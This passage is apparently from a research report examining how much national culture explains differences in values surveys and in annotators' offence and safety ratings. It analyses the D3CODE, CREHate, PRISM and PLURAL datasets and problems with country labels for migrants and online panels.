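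He therefore repeated the test with ethnolinguistic groups, using data from the 2014–2015 round of Afrobarometer, a survey of political and social attitudes in 35 African countries. He identified the groups mainly by respondents' stated ethnic community, cultural group or tribe, and in some cases by home language. He used groups with at least 50 respondents and weighted their answers to adjust for differences in age and sex. In the 26 sub-Saharan countries with more than one such group, 126 of 187 groups (67.4%) clustered with others from their own country, compared with 90.6% of the regions in the earlier study. In the five countries that appear in both studies, the figures were 63% for ethnolinguistic groups and 87% for regions.

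The overall figure combines very different results from individual countries. All 12 of Liberia's groups fell into one cluster, as did all nine of Botswana's. Uganda's 14 groups were spread over nine clusters, with no more than three in any of them, and each of Zambia's four groups was in a different cluster. Van Pinxteren concludes that national culture is a usable concept in some African countries and not in others, and that researchers have to examine each case separately. A nationality label may thus summarize values reasonably well in Liberia but poorly in Uganda.

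The 67.4% figure may overstate how well national borders match differences in values. It counts the groups in each country's largest cluster, so Zambia adds one group even though none of its groups clustered together. It also includes Botswana, Lesotho and Madagascar, where a single ethnolinguistic group dominates. Without these three countries, the figure falls to 104 of 165 groups, or 63%.

The choice of questions matters too. Afrobarometer is mainly about democracy and government, and van Pinxteren's 32 questions included the president's performance, the state of the economy and the direction of the country. People in one country were judging the same president and the same economy, which would make their answers similar even if their values differed. He chose the questions because their country averages correlated at least weakly with known dimensions of culture, but this does not remove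 the problem. Minkov and Hofstede's choice is also open to doubt because they found their 26 questions by trial and error.

### Why both sides can be right

Critics of national culture mostly describe individuals, while its defenders describe averages. A short calculation connects the two. Let *s* be the between-country share among individuals, so that 1 − *s* is the share of variation within countries. If a researcher averages the answers of *n* randomly chosen people from each country, the differences between countries stay the same, but the variation within countries shrinks to (1 − *s*)/*n*. The fraction of the variation among these averages that reflects real differences between countries is then

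*s* ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*) = (*n* × *s*) ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *s*)

Psychologists call this the Spearman–Brown formula and its result the reliability of the average. That reliability is also the expected correlation between two sets of country averages if two teams each independently sampled *n* people per country.

Suppose that the share is 3%, which is within Gerhart and Fang's range. The average of three people then has a reliability of 0.08, so nearly all of the differences between such averages are due to chance. With 100 people per country the reliability is 0.76, and with 1,000 it is 0.97. Reaching 0.8, a common minimum in psychological research, takes about 130 people per country. The number falls quickly as the share rises:

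| Between-country share | Reliability with 5 people | With 100 people | With 1,000 people | People needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 396 |
| 3% | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 130 |
| 10% | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 36 |
| 25% | 0.63 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 12 |

When differences between countries account for 3% of the variation among individuals, they account for 97% of the variation among averages of 1,000 people per country. The World Values Survey usually questions about 1,200 people or more in each country, so researchers can confidently compare its national averages on most questions. A dataset with five annotators per country is usually too small for such comparisons of values.

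A national average can be reliable even when people in the country differ widely. Some of what averaging removes is stable disagreement within the country, although Akaliyski and colleagues describe it as "random noise". A devout farmer and a secular student may give opposite answers about divorce, and each may give the same answer every time. Their disagreement disappears into the national average just as careless answers do.

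The formula also assumes that researchers sample people at random from the whole country. If all of a country's respondents come from one university or one online panel, their average includes whatever sets that group apart from the rest of the country, and recruiting more people from the same source doesn't remove this bias. If the bias varies between countries as much as the true national averages do, the reliability of the sample averages as measures of the countries can't exceed 0.5.

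The meta-analysis by Taras and colleagues suggests that this problem can be severe. If 4.2% of the variation among individuals lies between countries, then averages from random samples of 100 people should have 81% of their variation between countries. Even if the share among individuals were only 1%, the share for averages should be 50%. The meta-analysis found only 16 to 21%, so samples from the same country must have differed by more than chance. Some studies had surveyed students and others managers. The studies also took place in different decades and used different versions of the questionnaire.

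This probably also explains why Akaliyski and colleagues found that nations accounted for most of the variation among towns and regions. All their data came from the same survey project. Each town also contains people of many ages and occupations, so differences between students and managers largely cancel out in its average, whereas a student sample preserves them. Nations therefore look like stronger cultural units when each average covers a cross-section of society than when it covers a narrow slice. Annotator pools made up of English-speaking users of online platforms are closer to narrow slices.

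Chance alone may also have put some of van Pinxteren's small African groups outside their national clusters. The minimum group size was 50, and if 3% of the variance in answers is between groups, an average of 50 people's answers has a reliability of 0.61. However, comparing the groups on 32 questions at once reduces this risk.

### Measuring the distance between populations

The between-country share gives one figure for a whole set of countries. To measure how far apart two particular populations are, Muthukrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Western, Educated, Industrial, Rich, and Democratic (WEIRD) Psychology*, adapted the fixation index, which geneticists use to express how much of the genetic variation in two populations lies between them rather than within them. They treated survey questions like genes and the possible answers like variants of a gene, and applied the index to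 the World Values Survey. The resulting cultural fixation index is 0 when the two populations choose each answer at the same rate, and 1 when each population is unanimous on every question and the two always give different answers.

For a question with two possible answers, the index compares two probabilities. The first is the chance that two people drawn at random from the combined populations disagree, with each population weighted equally. The second is the average chance that two people from the same population disagree. The index is the first minus the second, divided by the first. Unlike a comparison of averages on Hofstede's dimensions, it uses the full distribution of answers and doesn't require a prior theory of which dimensions matter.

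*Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) reports, for example, that 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child when the World Values Survey first reached their countries. Two people from the combined populations would have disagreed 45.8% of the time, and two from the same country 45.6% of the time on average, so the index for this question was only about 0.005. In the most recent surveys, the figures were 18% in Australia and 49% in Pakistan, which gives an index of about 0.11. The index had grown roughly twentyfold, but about 89% of the variation was still within the two countries.

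Jackson and Medvedev used a simpler measure in their own analysis of 40 questions and 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They defined value distinctiveness as the difference between a country's average and the median of all the country averages. Value distinctiveness rose over time, and country averages moved further apart on 27 of the 40 questions. The spread of averages on whether homosexuality is justifiable grew by 141%. Most of the increase on the fastest-diverging questions came before the fifth of the survey's seven waves, after which it levelled off.

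These findings count against Taras and colleagues' argument that travel, migration and global media are steadily reducing the cultural differences between countries. But they do not show that people within each country are becoming more alike, because national averages can move apart while people in the same country continue to disagree. Jackson and Medvedev also found that geographical closeness had become a stronger predictor of similar values. A country label may therefore have become more useful for distinguishing Australians from Pakistanis without becoming more useful for distinguishing people from neighbouring countries.

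The cultural fixation index works for any two groups, so it can also test whether shared religion makes people alike across borders. White, Muthukrishna and Norenzayan (2021) used it in *Cultural Similarity Among Coreligionists Within and Between Countries*, with World Values Survey data from 88 countries. People who shared a religious tradition and a similar level of commitment were closer in their values than people who did not, both within and across countries. This held when they left out questions that were openly about religion, and when they allowed for geographical and linguistic distance. Non-religious people in different countries also resembled one another. Nation was still a stronger predictor than religious tradition, which agrees with the overlaps that Hanel, Maio and Manstead reported for countries and denominations.

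## How much of annotators' disagreement does their country explain?

Annotators answer narrower questions than those in value surveys, such as whether a comment is offensive or a chatbot's reply is safe. Their country might matter more or less for these questions than for values in general. Salminen, Veronesi and colleagues (2018) gave an early answer in the title of their paper, *Online Hate Interpretation Varies by Country, but More by Individual*. Five years later, the offence ratings that Davani and colleagues collected in 21 countries made it possible to measure how much more ratings vary between individuals than between countries.

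### Offence ratings in 21 countries

The study suits this question because people from every region rated the same comments. Davani and colleagues divided the comments into sets of 35, and at least three people from each of the eight regions rated each set. Half of the participants received a definition of "extremely offensive" language, and the other half relied on their own. The comments were difficult. Half were mostly comments that earlier annotators had disagreed on, 40% mentioned a gender, sexual orientation or religion, and 10% expressed a moral sentiment.

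The average rating, on a scale from 0 to 4, was highest in the Arab Culture region (1.19) and Latin America (1.13). It was lowest, at 0.80, in Oceania and in the "Sinosphere", which covers China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. The differences remained when Davani and colleagues allowed for age, gender or socio-economic status. They were smaller, but remained, among participants who had received the definition.

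The widest of these gaps is 0.39 points. Individual ratings within a region have a standard deviation of roughly 1.2 to 1.5, so the gap is about 0.3 standard deviations. If ratings followed a normal distribution, a random rating from the Arab Culture region would be higher than a random rating from Oceania about 58% of the time. The actual ratings cluster at zero, so 58% is only a rough estimate.

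The gap is still highly significant, because the study has more than 500 people and about 18,000 ratings in each region. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) reanalysed the same data. Its estimates of how much people vary imply that the difference between two regional averages has a standard error of about 0.04 points. The widest gap is about nine times that, and even a gap of 0.09 points would pass the usual significance test.

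In Davani and colleagues' model, differences between individual annotators accounted for 39.5% of the variance in ratings, differences between countries for 2.9% and differences between regions for 0.7%. The rest presumably comes from differences between comments or has no identified source. Knowing an annotator's country and region could reduce the typical error in guessing a rating by about 2%, and also knowing how harshly that annotator usually rates could bring the total reduction to about 25%.

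A single rating is noisy, like a single survey answer. If we consider only how harshly people rate in general, country and region account for 3.6 of the 43.1 percentage points that the model attributes to people and places, or about 8%. That is within the 2 to 12% range that Hanel, Maio and colleagues gave for Schwartz's values, so offence ratings seem to depend on country about as much as values do.

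Researchers who merge countries into regions lose about four fifths of the geographical variance, because that much lies between countries in the same region. China, for example, was well below the Sinosphere's average of 0.80.

These figures are imprecise. If the 21 countries were a random sample, an approximate 95% interval for the country share would run from 1.5% to 7.5%. Differences between annotators make up about 22% of the variance in the model of Saakyan and colleagues, rather than 39.5%. Saakyan and colleagues grouped countries into cultural zones, which are clusters on the map of traditional and survival values. The zones accounted for 5.2% of the differences between annotators, or about 1% of all variance. Their model left out residents of the United Arab Emirates and included topics as well as comments, but neither choice clearly explains why their figure for individuals is so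 much lower. In both analyses, differences between individuals account for at least ten times as much variance as differences between countries or zones.

A difference between zones can also come mostly from particular age and gender groups. Saakyan and colleagues fitted a model in which the effects of age and gender could vary between zones. Men over 50 in the African-Islamic zone rated comments an estimated 0.76 points higher than men over 50 in the English-speaking zone, while the estimated gap between women aged 18 to 30 in the same two zones was 0.01. The size of a "cultural" difference in offence ratings therefore depends heavily on the age and gender of the annotators a company recruits. Saakyan and colleagues found no clear pattern of this kind in seven other datasets, but only D3CODE had balanced age and gender within each zone.

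### A person's values and a country's values

If country explains so little, personal values might explain more. Davani and colleagues gave every participant the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which scores people from 1 to 5 on six moral concerns, including Care, the concern to avoid harming others. They split each participant's Care score into the average for their country and their deviation from it, then estimated how strongly each predicted the ratings.

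Participants who scored one point above their country's average on Care rated comments 0.14 points higher. The *p*-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect, was below .001. Ratings were 0.27 points higher where the country's average was one point higher, but this difference was not significant by the usual standard (*p* = .087). In the version published in 2024, Davani and colleagues conclude that annotations mainly follow individuals' moral values rather than their countries' norms.

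Comparing *p*-values cannot establish this. The country coefficient is almost twice the size of the individual one, but it was not significant because it is estimated from 21 countries and the individual one from more than 4,000 people. For Purity, the concern to avoid bodily and spiritual contamination, both coefficients were 0.05, yet the *p*-value was below .001 for the individual coefficient and .530 for the country one.

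A *p*-value of .087 implies a standard error of about 0.16 for the Care coefficient and a 95% interval from roughly −0.04 to 0.58. The true effect of a country's average could therefore be zero or four times the individual effect. If it were 0.14, the same as for individuals, a study this precise would detect it only about 14% of the time. It would take about 210 countries, more than exist, to detect it 80% of the time.

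The paper's wording also leaves doubt about what the 0.27 measures. Davani and colleagues say in one place that they entered each participant's whole Care score into the regression, but in another they describe the result as the effect of the deviation. If they entered the whole score, 0.27 is how much the country effect exceeds the individual effect, and the country effect is 0.41.

Individual values do not explain much either, although they could still matter more overall because Care scores vary much more between people than between country averages. If Care scores had a standard deviation of one point, which would be high on a five-point scale, a coefficient of 0.14 would account for a variance of 0.14 squared, or about 0.02. Saakyan and colleagues put the variance between annotators at 0.43, so Care would explain about 5% of it, roughly as much as cultural zone does. This does not fit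 well with the 2024 version's statement that moral values play "a far more important role" than geo-cultural differences. Most of the variation in annotators' harshness remains unexplained by either.

### Other safety datasets

D3CODE is one dataset about one kind of judgement. To see whether its pattern holds more widely, Saakyan and colleagues screened 1,062 records for datasets on the safety of online content or AI output that report both the demographics of annotators and some geographical information about them. Only eight qualified. For each one they first fitted a model of the form

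rating = overall average + annotator's tendency + item's tendency + error

They then added the annotator's cultural zone and measured the drop in variance between annotators, which shows how much of that variance the zone accounts for.

On average it fell by 5.1%, about the same as when they instead added age, gender and, where recorded, ethnicity (5.3%). Adding zone significantly improved the model in six of the eight datasets. Here too, the effect was often small even when it was significant. In PRISM, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots and their ratings of the replies, the fall was 1.4%, with a *p*-value of .003.

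The average depends heavily on CulturalFrames, a dataset about stereotypes in AI-generated images, where the fall was 18.4%. In the other seven datasets, the average fall was 3.2%. CulturalFrames annotators judged images made for their own culture, so people in different zones saw different images, which may explain part of the apparent difference between zones.

CREHate, a hate speech dataset, is at the low end of the range. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) introduced it. It contains 1,580 online posts labeled by people in Australia, Singapore, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The paper explicitly equates culture with nationality but acknowledges that this leaves out differences within each country. The shares in the table are calculated from the variances that Saakyan and colleagues report.

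| Dataset | What annotators judged | Variance between items | Variance between annotators | Part of annotator variance due to zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3CODE | Offensiveness of comments | 22% | 22% | 5.2% |
| CREHate | Hate speech in posts | 53% | 7% | 0.4% |
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in images | 11% | 40% | 18.4% |

In CREHate, the post affects ratings far more than the reader does. In D3CODE, the two matter equally. One likely reason for the difference is the choice of texts. Salminen, Almerekhi and colleagues (2019), in *Online hate ratings vary by extremes*, analysed 5,665 ratings of 1,133 comments and found that people agree more at the extremes of a hate scale than in the middle. Davani and colleagues deliberately picked many comments from the middle for D3CODE. If they had included more obvious insults and more harmless remarks, individuals and countries would probably both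 have explained a smaller share of the variance. The 2.9% for country in D3CODE therefore applies to borderline English comments and should not be expected to hold for other material.

The near-zero result for CREHate also depends on how Saakyan and colleagues grouped the countries. Their zones put Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States together, and Singapore with South Africa. When they grouped countries by quadrant of the cultural map instead, Singapore and South Africa appear to have fallen into separate groups. Annotators in what seems to be the Singaporean group then had about a third higher odds of calling a post hateful than those in the group with the three Western countries, while the South African group did not differ significantly from the Western one. Grouping countries using data on values can therefore hide a difference that country labels would have kept.

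The kind of country label also matters. Annotators for DIVE, a dataset on the safety of AI-generated images, all lived in the United Kingdom or the United States but were born in 50 countries. Zones based on country of birth predicted their ratings (*p* = .003), but zones based on nationality did not (*p* = .344). In PRISM, country of birth did slightly better than country of residence. Country of birth may have done better in DIVE for reasons that have little to do with countries themselves, since zone added nothing once the model included ethnicity, age and gender.

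### Agreement about particular comments

The results so far concern how harshly people rate overall. Egyptians and Brazilians could have the same average rating and still object to different comments. The 2.9% for country would not include such a difference, because it would be counted in the model's unexplained variance. A fair test of country therefore needs a separate check for these differences.

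*D3CODE* does this with a ratio for each group of annotators:

group association = agreement within the group ÷ agreement between members and outsiders

The agreement coefficient is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. A ratio above 1 means members of a group agree with one another more than with outsiders. The analysis covered the eight regions and, for comparison, six clusters of people who gave similar answers to the moral questionnaire.

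The ratio was significantly above 1 for six of the eight regions and reached 1.36 in Sub-Saharan Africa and 1.31 in North America. In the Sinosphere it was 1.00, so people there agreed with outsiders as much as with one another. The ratios for the six moral clusters varied more. Only one was significantly above 1, though at 1.46 it was the highest of all. Another was 0.75, which means that the cluster's members agreed less with one another than with everyone else. Where people live therefore captured something about which comments they object to that their moral profile mostly did not, at least when clustering reduced that profile to six types.

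However, agreement was low everywhere. In Sub-Saharan Africa, the region with the highest ratio, it was 0.14 within the region and 0.10 with outsiders. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of three annotators who agree at 0.14 has a reliability of only about 0.33. Much of the apparent disagreement between regions about a single comment must therefore be due to chance. *D3CODE* gives three examples of comments with the strongest disagreement. In each, the majority called the comment offensive in four regions and not offensive in the other four. If a comment divided people evenly in every region, so that the regions did not differ at all, the majorities of three annotators per region would still split four to four 27% of the time.

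CREHate has the same problem, because each post gets one label per country, based on about five annotators there. If 60% of people in all five countries would call a post hateful, at least two of the five labels would differ about 85% of the time. If 80% would, this would happen about 26% of the time. Only disagreement beyond these rates is evidence of a difference between countries.

Saakyan and colleagues tried to count the items for which culture makes a practical difference. They divided the cultural map into four quadrants, according to whether a country scores above or below zero on each axis. For each item, they estimated the probability that a majority in each quadrant would consider it unsafe. In D3CODE, any rating above zero counted as unsafe. They called an item "culturally sensitive" if one particular quadrant had a probability above 0.5 of being the only one to consider it unsafe.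 About 10% of items qualified in most of the datasets, including 485 comments (10.9%) in D3CODE. They conclude that a company whose annotators all came from the other quadrants would wrongly label these items as safe.

Chance could account for many of them. One comment on their list, an attack on the Roman Catholic Church, had eight ratings from one quadrant and five from another. With groups of that size, the method would flag 23% of the comments that half of people everywhere consider safe, and 5.5% of those that 80% consider safe. The observed rate lies between these two. The church comment is unlikely to be due to chance, since none of the eight annotators in the first quadrant considered it unsafe, while all five in the second did. But cases this clear are rare. When Saakyan and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, the rate in D3CODE fell from 10.9% to 0.4%, or about 19 comments.

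The flagged comments in D3CODE are also very unevenly distributed, which chance alone would not easily produce. Annotators in the quadrant with traditional and survival values were the only group to object to 289 of them, while those in the quadrant with secular and survival values were the only group to object to 12. Annotators in the traditional and survival quadrant also rated comments 0.27 points higher on average than those in the secular and self-expression quadrant. Some of the 289 may therefore be borderline comments that the group flagged because it is stricter in general, rather than because they touch on something specific to its culture. Either kind of difference can matter to a company deciding what to show, but the distinction is important for claims about what a culture finds offensive.

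People still disagree when asked about their country rather than their own reaction. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety benchmark with separate items for each country, had two native speakers per country rate how sensitive each item was there, from 1 to 5. Their average agreement was 0.50, conventionally considered moderate, on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses. This figure can't be compared with those from D3CODE, which used a different measure and different items. But if a country's norms are clear, two people from that country should nearly agree when reporting them, and these pairs often did not.

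### Predicting one annotator's labels

Another test of a demographic label is whether it helps predict an individual's answers. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested this for gender, age, education and sexual orientation. They used 111,780 judgements of whether a comment was toxic, from 5,002 annotators. In their baseline model, a shared language model reads the comment and a separate output layer for each annotator predicts that person's judgement. They then added layers shared by all annotators of the same gender, or the same age group. As a control, they ran this version with annotators assigned to groups at random.

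The group layers made no significant difference. For women, the model scored 62.23 without a gender layer, 62.25 with one, and 62.41 when the groups were random. The score is macro F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to toxic and non-toxic labels. The random version had the highest average for most of the groups, though never by a significant margin.

Orlikowski and colleagues could not test the effect of country because all of the annotators were in the United States. Their model was also trained on other labels by the same people, about 17 each on average. The experiment therefore shows that knowing someone's gender or age adds little once a model has been trained on that person's labels. It does not rule out that these attributes help predict a stranger's labels, and Orlikowski and colleagues note that group membership can still serve as a starting guess.

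*Beyond Demographics* (2025), a follow-up led by Orlikowski, reached a similar result by training large language models to predict individuals' ratings. Adding gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve the predictions. Training on a person's own earlier annotations improved them by "a relatively large margin". This study also left out country, because it used only attributes recorded in all its datasets.

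Learning from someone's earlier annotations can work only if people have stable habits. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, looked for such habits in a task where annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another and explain why. They trained a classifier to identify which of four annotators had written a response. It was right 57% of the time when given a single label and explanation, compared with 25% by chance, and 96% of the time when given the average of 50 responses by the same person. Four annotators is a very small sample, and the classifier probably relied partly on writing style rather than judgement. Still, the experiment suggests that individual differences are easy to mistake for noise because they are faint in any one answer and become clear only across many answers from the same person.

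The variances that Saakyan and colleagues report are enough to compare country with personal history in D3CODE without a new experiment. The variance between annotators is 0.43, and the unexplained variance in a single rating is 1.11. If a researcher knows how harshly people in general rate a comment, one rating of it from each annotator accounts for 0.43/(0.43 + 1.11), or 28%, of the differences in how harshly annotators rate overall. Three ratings account for 54%. Cultural zone accounts for 5%, and country and region together for about 8% by the figures of Davani and colleagues. The country label is therefore most useful for people who have not yet rated anything, since a researcher learns more from a single rating of a well-studied comment.

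## Whom does a country label leave out or misplace?

A country label helps a researcher predict how a new annotator will rate only if that country shaped the annotator's judgement. A study's "country" field may record where an annotator was born, grew up, holds citizenship or lives now, or just the country the study recruited them to represent. These often differ for migrants, but the difference is easy to overlook because they are the same for most people.

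### One annotator, four countries

Suppose a woman was born in Nigeria, moved with her parents to South Africa at eight, and then to Britain at 18. She became a British citizen, kept her Nigerian passport, and settled in Canada at 32. She is now 34, and her profile with an online panel still lists Britain as her home.

| What the label records | Her label |
|---|---|
| Birth | Nigeria |
| Upbringing | Mostly South Africa |
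| Citizenship | Nigeria and the United Kingdom |
| Residence | Canada |
| Recruitment, from her panel profile | United Kingdom |

Published studies use different criteria, so she would qualify for some and not others. *GENDIS* (2026), a dataset of YouTube comments about gender, had three nationals each of India, Kenya and Nigeria label their own country's comments. A study that asked only for nationality could hire her as a Nigerian, although she left Nigeria at eight. *CulturalBench* (2024) recruited by nationality and by main residence before the age of 18, and no country meets both conditions for her. *JuICE* (2026), which tests whether language models can spot cultural errors, required annotators to have spent at least half their lives in the target country. Her longest stay is 14 years out of 34, so she would not qualify for any country. The World Values Survey samples residents, so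 it could interview her as part of its Canadian sample.

Some studies go further and look for people with no foreign ties. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) required ten years' residence and two native parents living in the same country. *VideoNorms* (2025) asked candidates whether they were raised monolingual and whether they saw themselves as monocultural or multicultural. Its six annotators, three American and three Chinese, all answered "monolingual" and "monocultural" and had never lived abroad. All six were also between 25 and 29 and had bachelor's degrees.

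Strict rules like these make it more likely that an annotator knows the country well. They also exclude children of immigrants and, in China, anyone who grew up speaking both Mandarin and another language. The people who remain probably agree with one another more than the whole population does, which makes the country look more uniform than it is. In the two-country example from the start of this report, screening that halved the variation among each country's annotators would raise the between-country share from about 4% to about 7%.

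A residence label can cover people with very different histories. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) recruited 104 people living in Canada or the United States. They were born in 23 countries, and 49 of them had migrated. Recruitment targeted people with experience of immigration, so the proportion of migrants is unusually high, but the label "Canada" or "United States" would have hidden these differences in background.

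### PRISM: born in 75 countries, living in 38

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) is unusually useful here because it records both where participants were born and where they live. It contains ratings of 21 language models from 1,500 people. The paper reports 75 countries of birth and 38 of residence, but its tables name only 74 and 37, so each total apparently counts "Prefer not to say" as a country.

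In PRISM, 88% of participants were born in the country where they lived, but that figure mostly describes a few large groups. Britain and the United States account for 42% of participants by birth and 48% by residence, and nine countries account for 72% by birth. Twenty-three countries contributed one person each. PRISM has 64 people born in New Zealand and nine born in India, which has more than 250 times New Zealand's population.

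Of the 74 countries where PRISM's participants were born, 40 had no participant who reported living there. None of the 19 people born in Nigeria reported living in Nigeria, and none of the nine born in India reported living in India. Most of PRISM's geographical breadth therefore comes from emigrants. Compared with the people who stayed, they may have different schooling, incomes and religions, and they may also differ in whatever made them leave.

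This matters for PRISM's regional results, which group people by where they were born. Kirk and colleagues found that the model llama-7b ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than overall. The dataset contains 60 people born in Asia outside the Middle East, but only 18 participants lived in that region, all of them in Japan or South Korea, so at least 70% of the Asian group lived elsewhere. The ranking may therefore reflect the preferences of Asian emigrants as much as those of people living in Asia. Kirk and colleagues warn that 94% of their Middle East group is from Israel.

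Kirk and colleagues recruited only fluent English speakers through Prolific, and tried to exclude emigrants by admitting only people whose profiles listed the same country for birth and residence. In their own survey, however, 179 participants (12%) named two different countries. They cite outdated or incorrect profiles as one reason people from unexpected countries appear in the sample, and they kept these participants.

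The 12% shows how often a panel's stored location data can disagree with a fresh answer, but it does not measure fraud. Someone who lies about where they live to qualify for paid work would presumably give the same false answer both times, so the comparison would miss it. Some mismatches are also not errors. In *Activating the Annotator*, seven of the 104 participants reported an experience that they lacked according to the screening, largely because the later question was broader.

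Researchers have few good ways to check claims they suspect are false. *Evaluating Cultural and Social Awareness of LLM Web Agents* (2024) compared each candidate's last name with common surnames from the culture. A surname is evidence of ancestry, which is a sixth kind of label. The woman born in Nigeria would probably pass as Nigerian on this test, and her Canadian grandchildren might too, but a lifelong resident of Lagos with a Lebanese surname would fail.

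*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the original participants two years later to test personalised models. The returning sample has much the same overall proportions as the first. People born in Britain and the United States again make up 42%, 63% are White (65% before), and 60% have a degree (59% before). The small national groups were not retained as well. Only one of the 19 people born in Nigeria and one of the 15 born in Denmark returned. People born in South Africa made up 77% of the African group in the first study and 96% in the second (47 of 49 people). A follow-up can thus match the original on every broad category and still lose most of the national variety within a group labelled "Africa".

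### Reliable about the wrong group

PRISM could not draw a globally representative sample from Prolific's pool of workers. Kirk and colleagues counted 111,572 fluent English speakers on the platform, 68% of them in the United States or Britain. Every worker in Africa who passed their filters lived in South Africa. Of the participants, 97% rated their English as advanced or better, 51% were not religious, and 2% were Muslim, compared with about a quarter of the world's population. Half were under 35. PRISM does not record whether participants live in cities, but in many countries good English and a reliable internet connection are much more common in cities than elsewhere.

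A researcher can compare a panel with the census on the characteristics that both record. Kirk and colleagues did this for Britain and the United States, where Prolific offered samples matched on age, gender and ethnicity. Even these samples differed somewhat from recent census data, and Kirk and colleagues could only partly correct for the differences. A match on such characteristics would still not show that the panel holds the same opinions as the country. Testing that would require asking the same questions of a panel and a representative sample.

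The size of the possible error follows from a short formula. Let *c* be the proportion of a population that a panel can reach. The gap between the panel's average and the national average, apart from chance, is

(1 − *c*) × (average of people it can reach − average of people it cannot)

Suppose a panel can reach only 40% of a country's adults, who would give a comment an average offence rating of 2, while the other 60% would give it 3. The national average is 2.6, so the panel's average is 0.6 points too low. This error is larger than the 0.4-point gap between the two countries in the earlier example. With a standard deviation of 1, the 95% interval for the panel's average runs from about 1.8 to 2.2 with 100 participants, and from 1.98 to 2.02 with 10,000. A researcher who reads the larger sample as the view of the country will be more confident in an estimate that is still about 0.6 points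 too low.

Balancing a panel by age and gender helps only if the people it recruits answer like others of their age and gender. A 60-year-old woman who speaks English and has a degree can count toward the quota for older women even if she is unlike most of them.

Very small panels often represent only a narrow part of a country's population. *JuICE* had 14 annotators for Bangladesh, 13 of them men, and ten for South Korea, nine of them women. Most annotators in each panel were 24 or younger. If the two panels disagreed about what counts as a cultural error, nobody could tell whether nationality or gender explained the difference. All ten annotators in *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, two for each of five countries, had university degrees, although the study required only a high school education.

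### Community Alignment and PLURAL

Two later projects tried to improve on PRISM. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected data from two groups in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people to match each country's population in age, gender, education and region, as well as race in the United States. A labelling platform supplied another 3,603 annotators, whose 233,319 comparisons of chatbot replies make up the Community Alignment dataset. Subsets totalling 2,215 of these annotators are balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Zhang and colleagues avoid calling the subsets representative, because they match the population less closely than the YouGov sample does.

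People who reuse the data can easily miss the distinction. The survey itself also has limits that its quotas don't show. Participants in India could answer in Hindi or English, so the sample can match India's regions and still leave out people who speak only Tamil or Bengali.

In the survey, people chose among replies that leaned towards traditional or secular values, or towards survival or self-expression. In all five countries, most people's scores lay near the middle, but a substantial proportion fell in every quadrant of the cultural map. Some of this spread is chance, because each person saw only 20 prompts, of which about seven would have concerned each dimension. People who picked at random among the three value-laden replies would have scores with a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The observed spread agrees with the wide variation within countries in values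 surveys, but it probably overstates how much individuals differ.

Zhang and colleagues also identified an omission that better recruitment cannot fix: annotators can prefer a traditional reply only if they are shown one. When the researchers sampled four replies in the usual way, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time. When they prompted a model to write four replies representing "diverse values", this rose to 60%. PRISM sampled replies in the usual way, so a devout participant may often have had to choose among secular answers, and her ratings would then look like everyone else's.

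In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) built a dataset without recruiting annotators. They criticise PRISM as heavily skewed towards Western and highly educated people, with over 65% of participants White and over 40% from Britain and the United States. The White share in PRISM's own table is 64.6%, but the criticism holds. They also fault Community Alignment for covering only three non-Western countries, though it covers two, Brazil and India.

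For their alternative, they drew 100 respondents in each of 20 countries from the combined World Values Survey and European Values Study, matched to the national population by sex, age and education. They kept the questions about what people ought to do. They then used language models to turn each respondent's answers into everyday dilemmas, each with one reply the person should prefer and one they should not. This produced about 500,000 comparisons.

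This approach includes people whom Prolific cannot reach, such as those who speak no English and never go online, but no respondent saw the replies. Instead, a language model predicted what someone who values obedience in children would want a chatbot to say about a disobedient teenager. The same value can imply different behaviour in different countries, so the model's assumptions may replace national differences.

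Agarwal and colleagues also report a result that favours country labels. Given a respondent's full set of survey answers, a simple classifier identified which of five countries the person came from 89% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Small differences on many questions add up, so a whole questionnaire can reveal a person's country even when single answers barely do. Inferring a person's answers from their country remains much less reliable.

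Agarwal and colleagues had to return to Prolific to test models trained on PLURAL. Prolific had too few participants in Malaysia and Zimbabwe, so they used evaluators from India, Brazil and Japan, who were disproportionately young and male. Because of this skew, they asked evaluators which reply was more typical of values commonly held in their country, rather than which one they preferred. This reduces the bias only to the extent that young men know what other people in their country value.

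### Annotators who have left the country

Some researchers recruit emigrants on purpose. *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (Liu, Samir and colleagues, 2025) compared social norms written by GPT-4 with those written by people from China, India, Iran and the United States. For each film plot, three people from the film's country wrote rules such as "It is rude to curse at people", and GPT-4 wrote rules for the same plot. Other people from that country then rated every rule for accuracy, for how specific it was to their culture, and for whether it was a stereotype.

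Annotators had to have lived in the country for at least five of the past 15 years, but the platform that supplied most of them has workers only in English-speaking countries. The Chinese, Indian and Iranian annotators all lived in the United States, Canada or Britain. The groups were small, with ten people writing the Chinese rules and seven rating the Indian ones. Liu and colleagues used what psychologists call cultural priming. To bring the right culture to mind, they first showed each person five pictures, such as a flag, a landmark and a festival, and asked questions about them.

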